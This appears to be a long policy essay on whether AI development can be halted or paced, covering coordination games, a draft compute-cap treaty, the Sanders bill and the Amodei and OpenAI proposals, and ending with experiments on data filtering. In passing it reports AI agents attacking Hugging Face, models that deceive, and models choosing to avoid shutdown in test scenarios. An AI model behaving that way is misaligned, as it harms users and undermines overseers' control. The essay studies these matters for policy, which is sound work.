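In her 2026 essay, Grace objects to the slogan "we can't prevent progress" because "progress" normally means that things get better, while the dispute is about whether people should acquire more technical knowledge and tools. Using one word for both assumes that more technology is always an improvement. She thinks the slogan is false in either sense. People have often stopped things from getting better, and would do so again if they built machines that destroyed humanity. They also routinely slow the growth of technology, as drug regulators do. Most people don't think of the pharmaceutical industry as slowed down, perhaps because they have never seen it work any other way.

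Grace then asks determinists what they think determines the speed of technology. If funding, the price of inputs and regulation have no effect, speeding technology up should be as impossible as slowing it down, and few people who invest in AI believe that. If they do have an effect but governments will never use them, the determinists' claim is a forecast about politics. If determinists mean only that nobody can stop all research, Grace accepts this, because slowing AI a lot would generally be enough. Lovely similarly can't rule out that people will build AGI at some point over many thousands of years, but he thinks it matters a great deal whether they do so in five years or a hundred.

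Lovely also asks why anyone who thinks AGI is inevitable would bother to persuade others that it is. He suspects that many of AGI's promoters know they could lose a public vote and say "inevitable" to avoid having one. This argument is no better than Sacks's remark about the companies' motives. Barnett and colleagues also have a consistent answer to Lovely's question, because they want automation to come sooner and think that persuading people will help.

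But they admit that what people believe affects the timing. A forecast that AI is unstoppable can lead investors to fund it and politicians not to bother with laws against it. The reply to the commenter who listed AI's three difficulties made this point about the first, the lack of scientific and political agreement. Treating that lack as permanent means assuming that the case for caution can't win because it hasn't won yet.

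Believing that a halt is possible won't bring one about if rivals really can't check on each other. A country that stopped alone because it wrongly expected others to follow might lose its lead for nothing.

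## The view that AI development can be halted by agreement

Much of the argument that people could agree to stop goes back to Katja Grace's 2022 essay. Grace was writing for other people who worried about AI, many of whom dismissed slowing it down as hopeless or extreme. She was only tentatively in favour of slowing AI, and she didn't propose a treaty. But she thought it was inconsistent that people who would happily spend decades trying to make a superintelligence safe had given up on persuading anyone not to build one.

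Grace argued that restraint in developing technology is common. American regulators, for example, banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the disease killed about 500,000 people a year. Valuable technologies also go undeveloped when nobody objects to them. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould affected bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939. Grace concluded that the economic forces behind technology are weaker than people think. That may be true in general, but penicillin in the 1930s attracted far less investment than AI does.

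Grace also thought that people picture agreement too narrowly, as a treaty that everyone is tempted to break. People avoid some things without a treaty. Hardly anyone wants to eat sand, and few people wear Victorian clothes in the street because it would look odd. If advanced AI would probably kill the people who build it, spreading that knowledge could prevent much of the development that a treaty would ban. Stigma and similar laws in different countries could prevent some of the rest.

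She used a simple game to show how much depends on the danger. Two sides each own ten units of wealth, and either can build a weapon for one unit. In an ordinary arms race, a side that builds alone takes everything the other owns. Grace then supposed that building might also destroy everything both sides have. One side's average gain or loss is:

| | No risk of disaster | 50% risk | Certain disaster |
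|---|---|---|---|
| Neither side builds | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| This side builds alone | +9 | −1 | −11 |
| The other side builds alone | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| Both build | −1 | −6 | −11 |

If building AI carries no risk of disaster, each side does better by building whatever the other does, which is the prisoner's dilemma. If disaster is certain, neither side ever gains by building. If the risk is 50%, each side does best by doing the same as the other, so both can hold back as long as each expects the other to.

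On these numbers, copying is best whenever the risk is between 45% and 90%. Grace says the numbers are invented, and extinction would be far worse than losing ten units. If disaster meant a loss of a thousand units and the prize stayed the same, the lower limit would fall from 45% to about 1%. So two governments that believe there is even a small risk of extinction may both prefer a joint halt, and they would then need to assure each other that they have stopped. A government that thinks the risk is negligible, or the prize enormous, is still in an arms race.

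Grace also argued that if only fear of China keeps the United States from slowing down, China could propose that both slow down and expect the United States to accept. She conceded that huge efforts might delay AI by only a couple of years. But public opinion can change quickly, and a year's delay might win enough support for a longer one.

*Why stopping the development of AGI is hard but doable*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes her essay at length. Even its author agreed in the comments that people were very unlikely to slow AI's development by more than half in the next few years.

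### Who would have to agree

The physicist Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, makes the case for an agreed halt in *Keep the Future Human* (2025), arguing that humanity should not build AGI or superintelligence for now. He argues that powerful AI takes enormous amounts of computing, which he compares in the part titled *How to not build AGI* to enriched uranium, because it is scarce, expensive and hard to produce. Once governments had set a legal limit on computing, he thinks, checking it would require the cooperation of only a handful of large companies. Scher and colleagues, whose draft treaty would halt the development of superintelligence, estimate that the top AI companies also have only around 5,000 researchers, of whom probably a few hundred are critical.

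Aguirre also argues that every government is in danger, including one that wins the race. Keep the Future Human's *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?* lists four ways a race can end:

1. The racers stop, by agreement or because someone forces them to.
2. One side builds AGI and uses it to stop the others.
3. The racers destroy one another's ability to continue.
4. Several of them reach superintelligence at about the same time.

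He thinks the second is hardly possible without a war, because rivals with nuclear weapons would see that they were about to lose their power and would try to steal or destroy the AI first. In the fourth, he expects people to lose control of the AI, and then every government to lose control of its country.

He takes hope from the end of the Cold War. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to deep cuts in their arsenals after they realised that a nuclear attack would be disastrous for the attacker, even if nobody struck back. But their leaders had seen what nuclear weapons do, and there is no comparable experience of superintelligence.

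An agreement between only the United States and China would not halt AI development for long. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries paused and did nothing about the rest of the world, somebody else would probably catch up in a couple of years. So they want the two countries to lead a coalition, and expect almost every other state to join because of the two countries' influence, the benefits of membership or, if necessary, sanctions.

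### The draft treaty

The draft that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025 has fifteen articles. Its members would promise not to build superintelligence, which the draft defines as AI so capable that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody can safely test a system against that definition, so the working limits are on compute:

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No permission necessary |
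| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve it |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Illegal, apart from agreed exceptions |
| Further training of an existing model above 10²³ FLOP | Illegal, apart from agreed exceptions |

A developer in the middle band would have to show officials its code and data, and use only methods from an approved list.

One objection is that the cap is lower than the compute used to train some existing models. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had passed 10²⁴ FLOP. People could keep using them, because the cap applies only to new training. Scher and colleagues set it low because nobody knows at what scale models become dangerous, and because developers learn to get more from the same compute. They would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before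 training it. A compute cap will therefore stop some harmless models and may miss a small dangerous one, but developers can know before training whether they would break the rules.

The separate limit on further training exists because many existing models have open weights. Governments can't stop people from running these models, but might stop them from making large improvements. The limit would not catch small changes. By a common rule of thumb, fine-tuning a model with 70 billion weights on ten million words takes about 5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, less than a thousandth of the level at which monitoring begins. So criminals could still retrain the open models they already have.

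The rules on chips are stricter than those on training. Within 120 days, each country would have to find and register every cluster with more computing capacity than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Owners could keep their clusters and use them remotely, but the clusters would have to be in declared facilities where inspectors could monitor them. A cluster just within the limit would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. Officials would track new chips from the factory, and any factory they couldn't monitor would have to stop making them.

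An executive council, at first made up of only the United States and China, would run the treaty by consensus. Countries outside it would usually be unable to buy AI chips or the machines for making them, though they could still rent monitored chips in member countries. The plan also relies on threats against countries that have not agreed to it. If one of them tried to build superintelligence, members could impose sanctions, sabotage its computers and, as a last resort, bomb its data centres. The other members would agree not to treat this as aggression. Since the treaty presumes that anyone breaking its training limits is trying to build superintelligence, a country that never signed could face an air strike for training a large model.

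Scher and colleagues say that governments lacked the will to sign such a treaty in 2025, so they outline a way to reach it in stages. The United States and China would begin with a joint declaration, including a promise not to be the first to use AI to attack power grids, hospitals or elections. Next they would exchange confidential annual reports on their most powerful systems and warn each other of large training runs. They would then negotiate limits and try out inspections before bringing the full treaty into force. The plan's main attraction for a government that doubts the danger is that each step would be useful without the next.

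### Why the draft restricts research, and why for decades

A limit on compute alone would become less effective every year. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year as methods improve. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today would take 10²⁴ in a little over four years. Inspectors would have to monitor smaller and smaller clusters, and eventually home computers. Progress can also come in jumps, as when the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed to about a seventh. An approach unlike current AI might need few chips.

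The draft therefore restricts research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, as well as research on training outside monitored sites and on better AI chips. Officials would monitor some of this work and ban the rest, which nobody could fund, publish or teach. Scher and colleagues call restricting research "normally a bad idea", but point out that American law has treated information about nuclear weapons as secret by default since 1946. Research on particular uses, such as diagnosing disease or finding drugs, would stay legal. This distinction will be hard to enforce, because a method that makes medical models cheaper to train may well do the same for general ones.

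The draft has no end date, and Scher and colleagues expect that a halt may have to last for decades. They accept that five years might reduce the risk substantially, but worry that nobody knows how hard it will be to solve alignment, the problem of making AI reliably pursue the goals people intend. Governments would also need time to prepare for mass unemployment, misuse and concentrated power. If these problems turned out to be easy, leaders could end the halt early.

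Some researchers think AI itself could solve alignment quickly, so a short pause would be enough. Scher and colleagues reply that an early AGI may not be clever enough to solve the problem, and that one that is clever enough may be too dangerous to rely on. This is a reason not to count on a short pause, but it doesn't show that a long one is necessary.

Ending the halt may also be harder than the proposal implies. The proposal includes conditions for lifting it, such as a record over several years of solving alignment problems, but any change to the treaty would need the consent of both the United States and China. Either could therefore prolong the halt after the other thought it safe to end it. A member could leave on twelve months' notice, but only after giving up or disabling its large chip clusters, and it would still face attack if it then tried to build superintelligence. These rules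 make sense if leaving early is the greatest danger, but they also mean that someone who supports a ten-year pause could end up with a much longer one.

Grace found it hard to understand the fear that AI research would never restart, and thought that delays usually end. She may be right about delays caused by stigma or slow regulators, but this treaty is designed to be hard to leave.

### Aguirre's limits on AGI

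Aguirre would leave more of AI development alone. He defines AGI as AI that combines three properties:

- autonomy, which means that it can carry out long tasks without much human supervision;
- generality, which means that it can do many kinds of task, including ones its developers didn't train it for;
- intelligence, which means that it matches human experts at what it does best.

In his view, a self-driving car has only autonomy, OpenAI's GPT-4 had only generality, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, has only intelligence. He thinks the most serious dangers come from systems that combine all three.

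This is also Aguirre's answer to people who fear losing the benefits of AI. In Keep the Future Human's *Engineering the future*, he proposes ruling out AGI and superintelligence that people can't control, while continuing to build many other forms of AI. A tool for finding drugs can be highly intelligent without acting on its own or knowing anything about law. Grace, like Lovely, saw similar promise in specialised AI. But businesses want AI that can do a whole job, and most jobs need a mixture of intelligence, autonomy and generality, so Aguirre's plan would give up a good deal of the economic benefit while keeping much of the scientific benefit.

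Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes* set out rules that become stricter as a system combines more of the three properties. A developer could train a system strong in only one without permission, but would have to register a system strong in two. For a system strong in all three, a government would have to approve the safety plan before training, and the developer would have to guarantee before release that the risk was low and that people could switch the system off.

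Under his proposal, no system, whatever its properties, could use more than 10²⁷ FLOP in training or run faster than 10²⁰ FLOP per second until countries agreed to raise the limits. His training cap is a thousand times higher than the one in the draft treaty. Unlike the treaty's cap, it includes the teacher model's compute in a distilled model's total, so developers could not use distillation to get around it.

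Aguirre knows that laws take time, so he would begin with liability. The developer of a system with all three properties would have to pay for any harm it did, even without proof that the developer had been careless, and executives could face prison in the worst cases. Developers of systems that were clearly weak, narrow or unable to act on their own could be exempt from this stricter rule. He hopes that companies would then choose not to build AGI until they could make it safe.

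Aguirre's categories fit current AI systems somewhat less well than when he published them in March 2025, because systems have since become much better at acting alone. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in 2026 were probably already strong in all three properties. Under his rules, such agents would need a government's approval. This requirement is less drastic than a ban, but it would still cover much of what leading companies now make.

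He also suggests how one country could go first. The US government would tell companies that operate in America or use American chips to stop any training above the cap. It would also warn other countries that it might lift the pause if they didn't follow, so the United States wouldn't be committed to pausing alone. Negotiations would then lead to an international agency like the one that inspects nuclear sites.

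### Prohibition now

In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026), Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, urges governments to prohibit superintelligence instead of "waiting for another warning shot".

Scher and colleagues argue that waiting is risky because nobody can predict when a dangerous ability will appear, and chips spread in the meantime. They add that once somebody has trained an AI that can do much of AI research, governments would have to control how people run models as well as how they train them, which takes far more intrusive monitoring. They wrote their draft with the models of 2025 in mind, so parts of it may already be too lenient.

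Accidents may persuade governments, however. Aguirre thinks it will probably take an intense campaign or a significant disaster caused by AI for enough people to see the danger.

On 23 September 2026, the day Miotti's article appeared, Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas unveiled the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would ban superintelligence permanently and pause the most advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. After that, developers would need federal approval to deploy advanced systems. Their summary from earlier that month, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, sets out penalties of up to 20 years in prison for people and a "corporate death penalty" for companies, and compares the prison terms to those for illegally developing nuclear weapons.

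The summary defined superintelligence very broadly, as any AI that could "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a wide range of tasks, or that somebody could easily modify to do so. Existing models arguably meet that definition. Aguirre said in 2025 that current AI systems, which could speak 50 languages and read a book in seconds, were already superhuman in many ways.

The bill itself was narrower. It defines superintelligence as a system that exceeds human cognitive ability, or that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). Removing "match" helps, but a court would still have to decide which human abilities a system must exceed, and by how much. In November the magazine Reason argued that the ban would make today's AI a crime. A compute limit would be crude,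 but it would give developers clearer warning, which seems worth the tradeoff when they could go to prison.

The Act would also legally require all American companies to exclude dangerous behaviours that some now exclude by choice. The new department would monitor advanced systems and supervise the removal of dangerous abilities, such as evading a shutdown command or launching unauthorised cyberattacks. American law can't bind developers in most of the world, so the bill would also direct the government to seek international agreements and use export controls. Unless those succeeded, the Act would amount to a pause by one country, which Scher and colleagues expect would gain only about six months.

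Several employees of AI companies supported the bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI and an engineer at Google DeepMind who said he was speaking for himself. But Cappelletti gave it little chance in a Republican-controlled Congress that had struggled to agree on much weaker rules. It had not become law by early December 2026. In November Casar named a smaller measure as a priority for the next Congress. It would ban recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems.

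## The view that AI development can be slowed but not stopped

Dario Amodei and Sam Altman both warned during 2026 that AI was becoming dangerous faster than people could make it safe. Both wanted to slow AI down enough for safety research to catch up, rather than ban it. In a September letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lead lawmakers behind state AI safety laws called coordinated pacing probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe. Even some enthusiasts for fast progress could accept slowing down. Rao (2026) summarised the reasoning as "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI" in *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing*.

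Many supporters want AI to advance more slowly than it otherwise would, which may still be faster than it advances today. Dean Ball, who works on strategy at OpenAI, said he had in mind a temporary slowdown to a rate well above the current one. Samuel Hammond, a policy analyst whom Mowshowitz also quotes, explained why that rate could count as slow. He said delays in human research had given people time between models to test them and repair software. Once AI did all the research, he expected a leap like the one from OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.6, which had taken months, at least every 24 hours. People who find that forecast absurd will see much less need for pacing.

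### The July 2026 letter

The employees who asked the US government for tools to slow AI down published their letter, "Pacing the Frontier", on 28 July 2026. They wrote that the leading AI companies thought they might be close to automating AI research, and that AI could then improve faster than people could understand or control it. They said society might need more time, but nobody yet had the means to slow every company and country down together, so they wanted the effort to be international.

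The frontier AI developers' letter did not ask anyone to slow down yet. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* pointed out that the letter called for neither a stop nor a pause. The letter also left open what the tools for pacing research would be and how anyone would know when to use them.

Willison (2026) reported that the letter had 1,224 signatures at first and 1,324 by early August. According to an early count reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, about 10% of Anthropic's staff, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's had signed. Senior people were more likely to sign, and the signers included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the letter.

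This is good evidence that many people who build AI worry about how fast it is advancing, but weaker evidence that they think its development can't be stopped. The letter asked only for the ability to choose, so people could sign it whether or not they wanted to stop. One OpenAI signer wrote that he opposed stopping, while another, Micah Carroll, thought the world might soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban.

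Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute thought the wording far too soft. He argued that if engineers disagreed about whether a bridge had a 2–20% or a 90% chance of collapsing, somebody would close it at once. He wanted the signers to ask for the option to stop before automated research got out of control. Mowshowitz preferred that version, but thought many fewer people would have signed the letter if it had used the word "stop".

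### Amodei's case for slowing now

Amodei wrote in his September 2026 essay that the pause some people called for in 2023 would have made little sense, because developers wouldn't have known what to do with the time. The models of 2023 couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone very effectively, so studying them to learn how to control powerful AI would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. The models of 2026 could do both, and sometimes did, so researchers could learn a great deal from them.

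Two things had changed Amodei's mind about the pace of AI development. AI was contributing so much to building the next generation of AI that progress had accelerated sharply since about the summer. OpenAI agents then attacked Hugging Face. The attack did little damage, but Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

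Amodei's argument about 2023 is convincing for experiments on models, but much of the work that a slowdown depends on doesn't need a powerful model. Governments could have spent 2023 writing laws, training inspectors and working out how to monitor data centres. Three years later, the July signers were still asking for someone to start building such tools. The same argument could also be made against slowing down now, since next year's models will teach researchers more than this year's. Amodei therefore has to show that the danger has grown enough to outweigh the benefit of waiting, and the Hugging Face attack is his best evidence that it has.

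He proposed three steps, which need not happen in order:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators, such as the research group METR, lasting access like an employee's. These embedded evaluators check that the company keeps its safety promises, and they examine how it trains its models as well as the finished products.
2. Frontier companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
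3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as each side can check what the other does.

Anthropic committed to the first step immediately. The second may violate antitrust law because competitors would be agreeing to hold back their products, and this is one reason Amodei wants government support. Hammond suggested using section 708 of the Defense Production Act, an American law that can shield companies from antitrust claims when they cooperate at the government's request. A group of companies could then share safety methods, pay for outside testing and enforce delays on its members.

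The third step is the least developed. The Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies*, a reply to an earlier essay by Amodei, argued that if the risks are as large as he believes, democracies can't manage them alone. It proposed a United Nations process on checking frontier AI, and a body with the authority to restrict the most dangerous systems. Amodei wants an agreement with China, but by November he was describing it as something the United States should pursue while keeping its export controls. China may be reluctant to slow down at the request of a country that is trying to keep it behind.

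### Five principles for a law

In Amodei's November sequel, he again called stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", though he added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. He then outlined a law for companies at or near the frontier. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, quotes most of its five principles at length, and Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, summarises them all:

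1. **Risk assessments.** A company would have to assess the risks whenever it began training a new frontier model or using one internally, and disclose serious incidents.
2. **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test every frontier model. The government could block a release, or even internal training, that posed an unacceptable risk.
3. **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier company would have to admit them.
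4. **A speed limit.** A company would have to wait, at first for perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. A government agency could lengthen the wait.
5. **Pacing the frontier.** Companies could not train or deploy models beyond certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety and security.

The speed limit is the newest idea. Companies have used AI for years to write routine code and make their chips work more efficiently, so a ban on AI that helps to build AI would outlaw ordinary work. Amodei wanted a line somewhere between that work and recursive self-improvement with no human involved. A waiting period sets the line by requiring time for people to study each model before it starts to change the next.

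Eli Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress and designs policies for slowing it. His group modelled a 60-to-90-day wait on every improvement, however small, starting in January 2027. Its median estimates were a delay of about two months for the full automation of AI research, and three and a half to five months for AI able to do nearly all white-collar work. Lifland calls these numbers highly uncertain. The delays are probably this short because people and older models would continue the research during each wait. The rule would matter more if AI progress sped up, because a 60-day wait would hinder a company that could build a better model every week much more than one that does so twice a year.

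### Altman and Brockman's moving limits

On 30 November 2026, the day Amodei's second essay appeared, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published the company's own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*. They argued that people should keep building smarter AI but limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, sets out Altman and Brockman's two principles. The limits could rise as safety methods improved and as people became more capable themselves. Developers would also have to show that their safeguards were good enough before passing each new threshold. The first threshold should depend on whether people could still monitor what models do. Altman and Brockman wanted all frontier companies to accept the same rules, so that careful ones wouldn't fall behind.

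Amodei's speed limit restricts how soon one model can help to build another, but doesn't cap what models may do. Altman and Brockman would set a cap and raise it over time. Their proposal resembles Amodei's fifth principle, but he gave the government the power to enforce his. Constantin notes that the OpenAI essay did not say where the first cap should be, who would check that companies obeyed it or what would happen to a company that didn't.

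To measure progress, OpenAI suggested perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. For a passage of *N* words (in practice, words or parts of words), it is

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

where each *p* is the probability that the model gave to the word that actually came next. A model that always gave the right word a probability of one in ten would have a perplexity of 10, and a perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1. The measure is cheap to calculate, and companies could all use the same secret test passages. But language models were better than people at guessing the next word long before they could do most human jobs, so perplexity alone can't show how far a model exceeds human intelligence. Developers can also make a model much better at a task by rewarding success, without making it any better at predicting text.

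Brock (2026), in *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity*, objects to measuring intelligence in amounts. Even so, a rough measure can support a useful rule, such as a limit on compute. The missing details are a bigger problem. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, thought the two principles were a fancy way of saying there were no limits. He was right that companies can't break a limit nobody has set. But Altman and Brockman also wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than lose human control, which, if they meant it, allows for a permanent halt.

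### Who should set the pace

Many objections to pacing concern the people proposing it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepted that Amodei was sincere but thought his plan would let the industry regulate itself. Karpf noted that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and argued that all of Amodei's proposals would benefit it.

Karpf was especially doubtful about embedded evaluators. Amodei had compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but the government requires banks to accept those supervisors and can impose heavy fines. Karpf asked who would pay the evaluators. If they earned as much as Anthropic's engineers, the money would probably come from people with a stake in the company. If they earned a fifth as much for similar work beside those engineers, they would eventually apply for jobs at Anthropic. He thought the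 likely result would resemble Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to expose fraud at its client Enron. He also quoted another critic, SE Gyges, who argued that METR had too few staff and no authority over Anthropic that the company couldn't revoke.

These are strong objections to a voluntary scheme. They apply less to the November proposals, under which the law would require evaluators and the government could block a model. In September, Amodei had already asked governments to make other companies accept evaluators. But Karpf's question about pay remains. A government levy on all frontier companies would be one answer, although evaluators could still leave for better-paid jobs in the industry.

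David Sacks's complaint that the companies want protection from lawsuits is part of a broader charge of regulatory capture, in which an industry gets the government to write rules in its favour. The Daily Wire had made that charge about an earlier Anthropic policy paper, accusing the company of using real geopolitical dangers to justify rules that would entrench its dominance.

Amodei's proposals partly support this charge. He promised that coordinated pacing would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage", which is also what companies in a cartel would want. Slowing down together could preserve the leaders' positions and spare them the cost of competing. His call for stricter controls on chip exports would also hurt Anthropic's Chinese rivals.

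Other parts of the plan would be strange choices for a company seeking protection. The rules would cover only companies at or near the frontier, so they wouldn't burden a small start-up. The speed limit would most restrict the company with the best model and give others a chance to catch up. According to passages quoted in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei also opposed weakening companies' liability for harm and wanted states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas. So Sacks's explanation doesn't fit the second essay, at least, very well. The details could still change in Congress, where the companies have lobbyists, which is a good reason for someone other than the companies to write the law.

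### Whether slowing is enough

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares AI developers to someone driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. In September he thought that Amodei wanted to slow to 50 km/h and that the only safe thing was to stop. After reading that Anthropic would begin with a 14-day wait of its own, he decided that 85 km/h was a more accurate figure.

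The comparison works if developers don't know where the danger begins and learn nothing as they approach it. Amodei thinks they learn more about how AI goes wrong from each model. If he is right, developing AI slowly helps them see the danger. But he also wrote that models might soon be capable of catastrophic damage, so researchers would have to learn quickly.

Lifland disagrees with Amodei about how long safety work will take. Amodei believes that the right choices can make the risks very small, and has suggested that an extra year or two could help greatly. Lifland expects that reducing the risks that far will take many years of slower progress. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused and seemed determined to race, he would resume research as slowly as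 the United States could without losing. So without an agreement he, like Amodei, would settle for slowing AI down, but he would try a pause first.

Geoffrey Irving, another researcher quoted by Mowshowitz, argued that a company should stop even if nobody had agreed to follow. He thought the danger was already great enough to justify stopping, as at the high-risk end of Katja Grace's game, and that if one company stopped, it would be easier for the rest to do so. Mowshowitz wasn't convinced the danger had reached that level by August 2026, but he was less sure than he had been two weeks earlier.

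### Whether slowing is easier than stopping

Amodei thinks AI development can be slowed but not paused. If the obstacle to a pause is a rival who won't cooperate, it isn't obvious why a slowdown would be easier.

Suppose American developers are nine months ahead of Chinese ones, and the Chinese continue at full speed. If the Americans stop, the Chinese catch up after nine months, and the frontier is then nine months behind where it would have been. If the Americans go at half speed instead, the Chinese take eighteen months to catch up. In that time the frontier advances by nine months of normal progress, so the delay is again nine months. Any other reduced speed gives the same delay. Unless an agreement or something else slows the rival, the leader can delay the frontier only by the length of its lead before the rival catches up.

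According to Parekh, Amodei says the American lead over China is rarely more than six to twelve months, which is usually shorter than the year or two he hopes to gain. He therefore needs China either to agree to slow down or to fall further behind because of export controls, and both outcomes would make a longer pause possible too. Copying by Chinese developers is also no reason to prefer a slowdown to a pause, since a pause would leave them even less to copy.

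Slowing has other advantages over a pause. Companies keep earning money, researchers get better models to study, and developers can save most of the delay for when models become most dangerous. These are good reasons to prefer a slowdown, but they don't make a pause infeasible.

An agreement to slow down also needs many of the same mechanisms as an agreement to stop. *Coordinated Pausing*, a proposal from when GPT-4 was OpenAI's leading model, set out four versions of a scheme, ranging from voluntary to legally required, in which companies would pause when tests revealed dangerous abilities. Evaluators who can confirm that a company has waited 60 days to use a model could also confirm that it is still waiting a year later. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as controlling when AI above a given level of capability is developed in a particular place, a definition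 under which a halt is pacing with a very late date.

The remaining argument that AI can't be stopped rests on a judgement about how much people will give up. More investors and governments may accept a slowdown because they would give up less than in a halt. A company that cheated on a two-month wait might gain a few weeks, while a country that cheated on a ten-year halt could gain an overwhelming advantage. It is therefore consistent to expect governments to accept a short delay but not a long one. That is a political forecast, though, and Anthropic hasn't always treated a pause as out of reach. Axios reported that in June 2026 Anthropic became the first frontier company to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause.

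Both November proposals could also lead to a halt if safety research went badly, because developers could not pass a threshold until their safeguards were good enough. If that took ten years, development beyond the threshold would stop for ten years. Governments would then have to enforce the kind of pause that Amodei calls infeasible, or let companies go ahead with models whose safeguards were inadequate.

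## What experiments and known cases show about training unwanted behaviour

Amodei, Altman and Brockman would all let developers go further once their safeguards were good enough. Researchers can test how well some safeguards hold up when other people get hold of a model. They have left dangerous material out of training and then tried to add it back, and they have deliberately trained models to behave badly. AI companies have begun to publish detailed accounts of how criminals, spies and rivals use their models. The experiments mostly involve small models, and many of the recent cases come from a single company, which limits the conclusions that either can support.

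### Leaving knowledge out

*Deep Ignorance* describes an attempt to train models that know little about the biology that is useful for weapons. The models had 6.9 billion weights each, which is small by the standards of 2026. The strictest filter removed 8.42% of the pretraining documents, taking out every one that contained two or more terms from the researchers' list. A model trained on the rest did about as well on general knowledge as one trained on unfiltered data, but it scored at about the level of chance on a version of the weapons-biology test that gave it no list of answers to compare.

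The researchers then trained the filtered models on the missing kind of text, using about 300 million tokens (words or parts of words). The models still resisted this training after 10,000 rounds of adjustment, more than ten times as long as models protected by other means. But each attempt took only about 17 hours on two chips, so a government or a well-funded group could try much harder. Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information it is given. When the researchers supplied a passage containing the answer, filtered models could use it well.

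*DETER* (November 2026) reports a less encouraging result. Its largest model trained with medical text filtered out needed only 100,000 tokens of medical papers to predict such text as well as an unfiltered model. *DETER* also tested suppression, which means training a model not to learn the medical text. The suppressed model needed about 2.1 million tokens to catch up, which is about 20 times as many but still only 0.01% of the text it had seen in pretraining.

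The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to. A model may quickly get better at predicting medical papers by picking up their vocabulary and style, whereas the questions in *Deep Ignorance* were about facts. The models in *DETER* were also trained on far less text, roughly 20 billion tokens against 550 billion, so the filtered model probably had less to learn before it matched the unfiltered one. Someone making a weapon needs facts and practical skill, so *Deep Ignorance* is probably the better guide to that danger. But its figure of 300 million tokens doesn't establish how much retraining filters in general can withstand.

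How much a filter helps also depends on who wants the knowledge back. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) studied filters that work on single tokens instead of whole documents. It concluded that a developer could restore the missing knowledge fairly efficiently, without retraining the model from scratch, while an outsider would find it quite expensive. A company could therefore keep a version of the model with that knowledge for approved virologists, for example. But the expense to outsiders doesn't protect against the company's own leaders, or a government that controls the company.

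Companies may also have a commercial reason not to filter. Mohri and Duchi (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, found that with enough computing power, pretraining on unfiltered web text worked better than filtering it, despite the junk in it. They tested quality filters, which usually discard far more text than a filter for weapons biology would. So their result doesn't show that a safety filter makes a model noticeably worse, and *Deep Ignorance* found no such loss.

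### Text about AI itself

Developers can't filter bad behaviour out of training text as neatly as they can filter out biology, but some researchers suspect that models pick up some of it from what people write about AI, including stories about machines that turn on their makers. Tice, Radmard and colleagues tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) by training four models of 6.9 billion weights on different mixtures of text. They then asked each model to choose between a good action and a bad one, such as avoiding a shutdown, in 4,174 short scenarios.

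For some of the scenarios, they had written extra training documents in which an AI faced a similar choice. These documents made up about 1% of the training text of the two models that received them. The models chose the bad action this often:

| Training text | Scenarios like those in the extra documents | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
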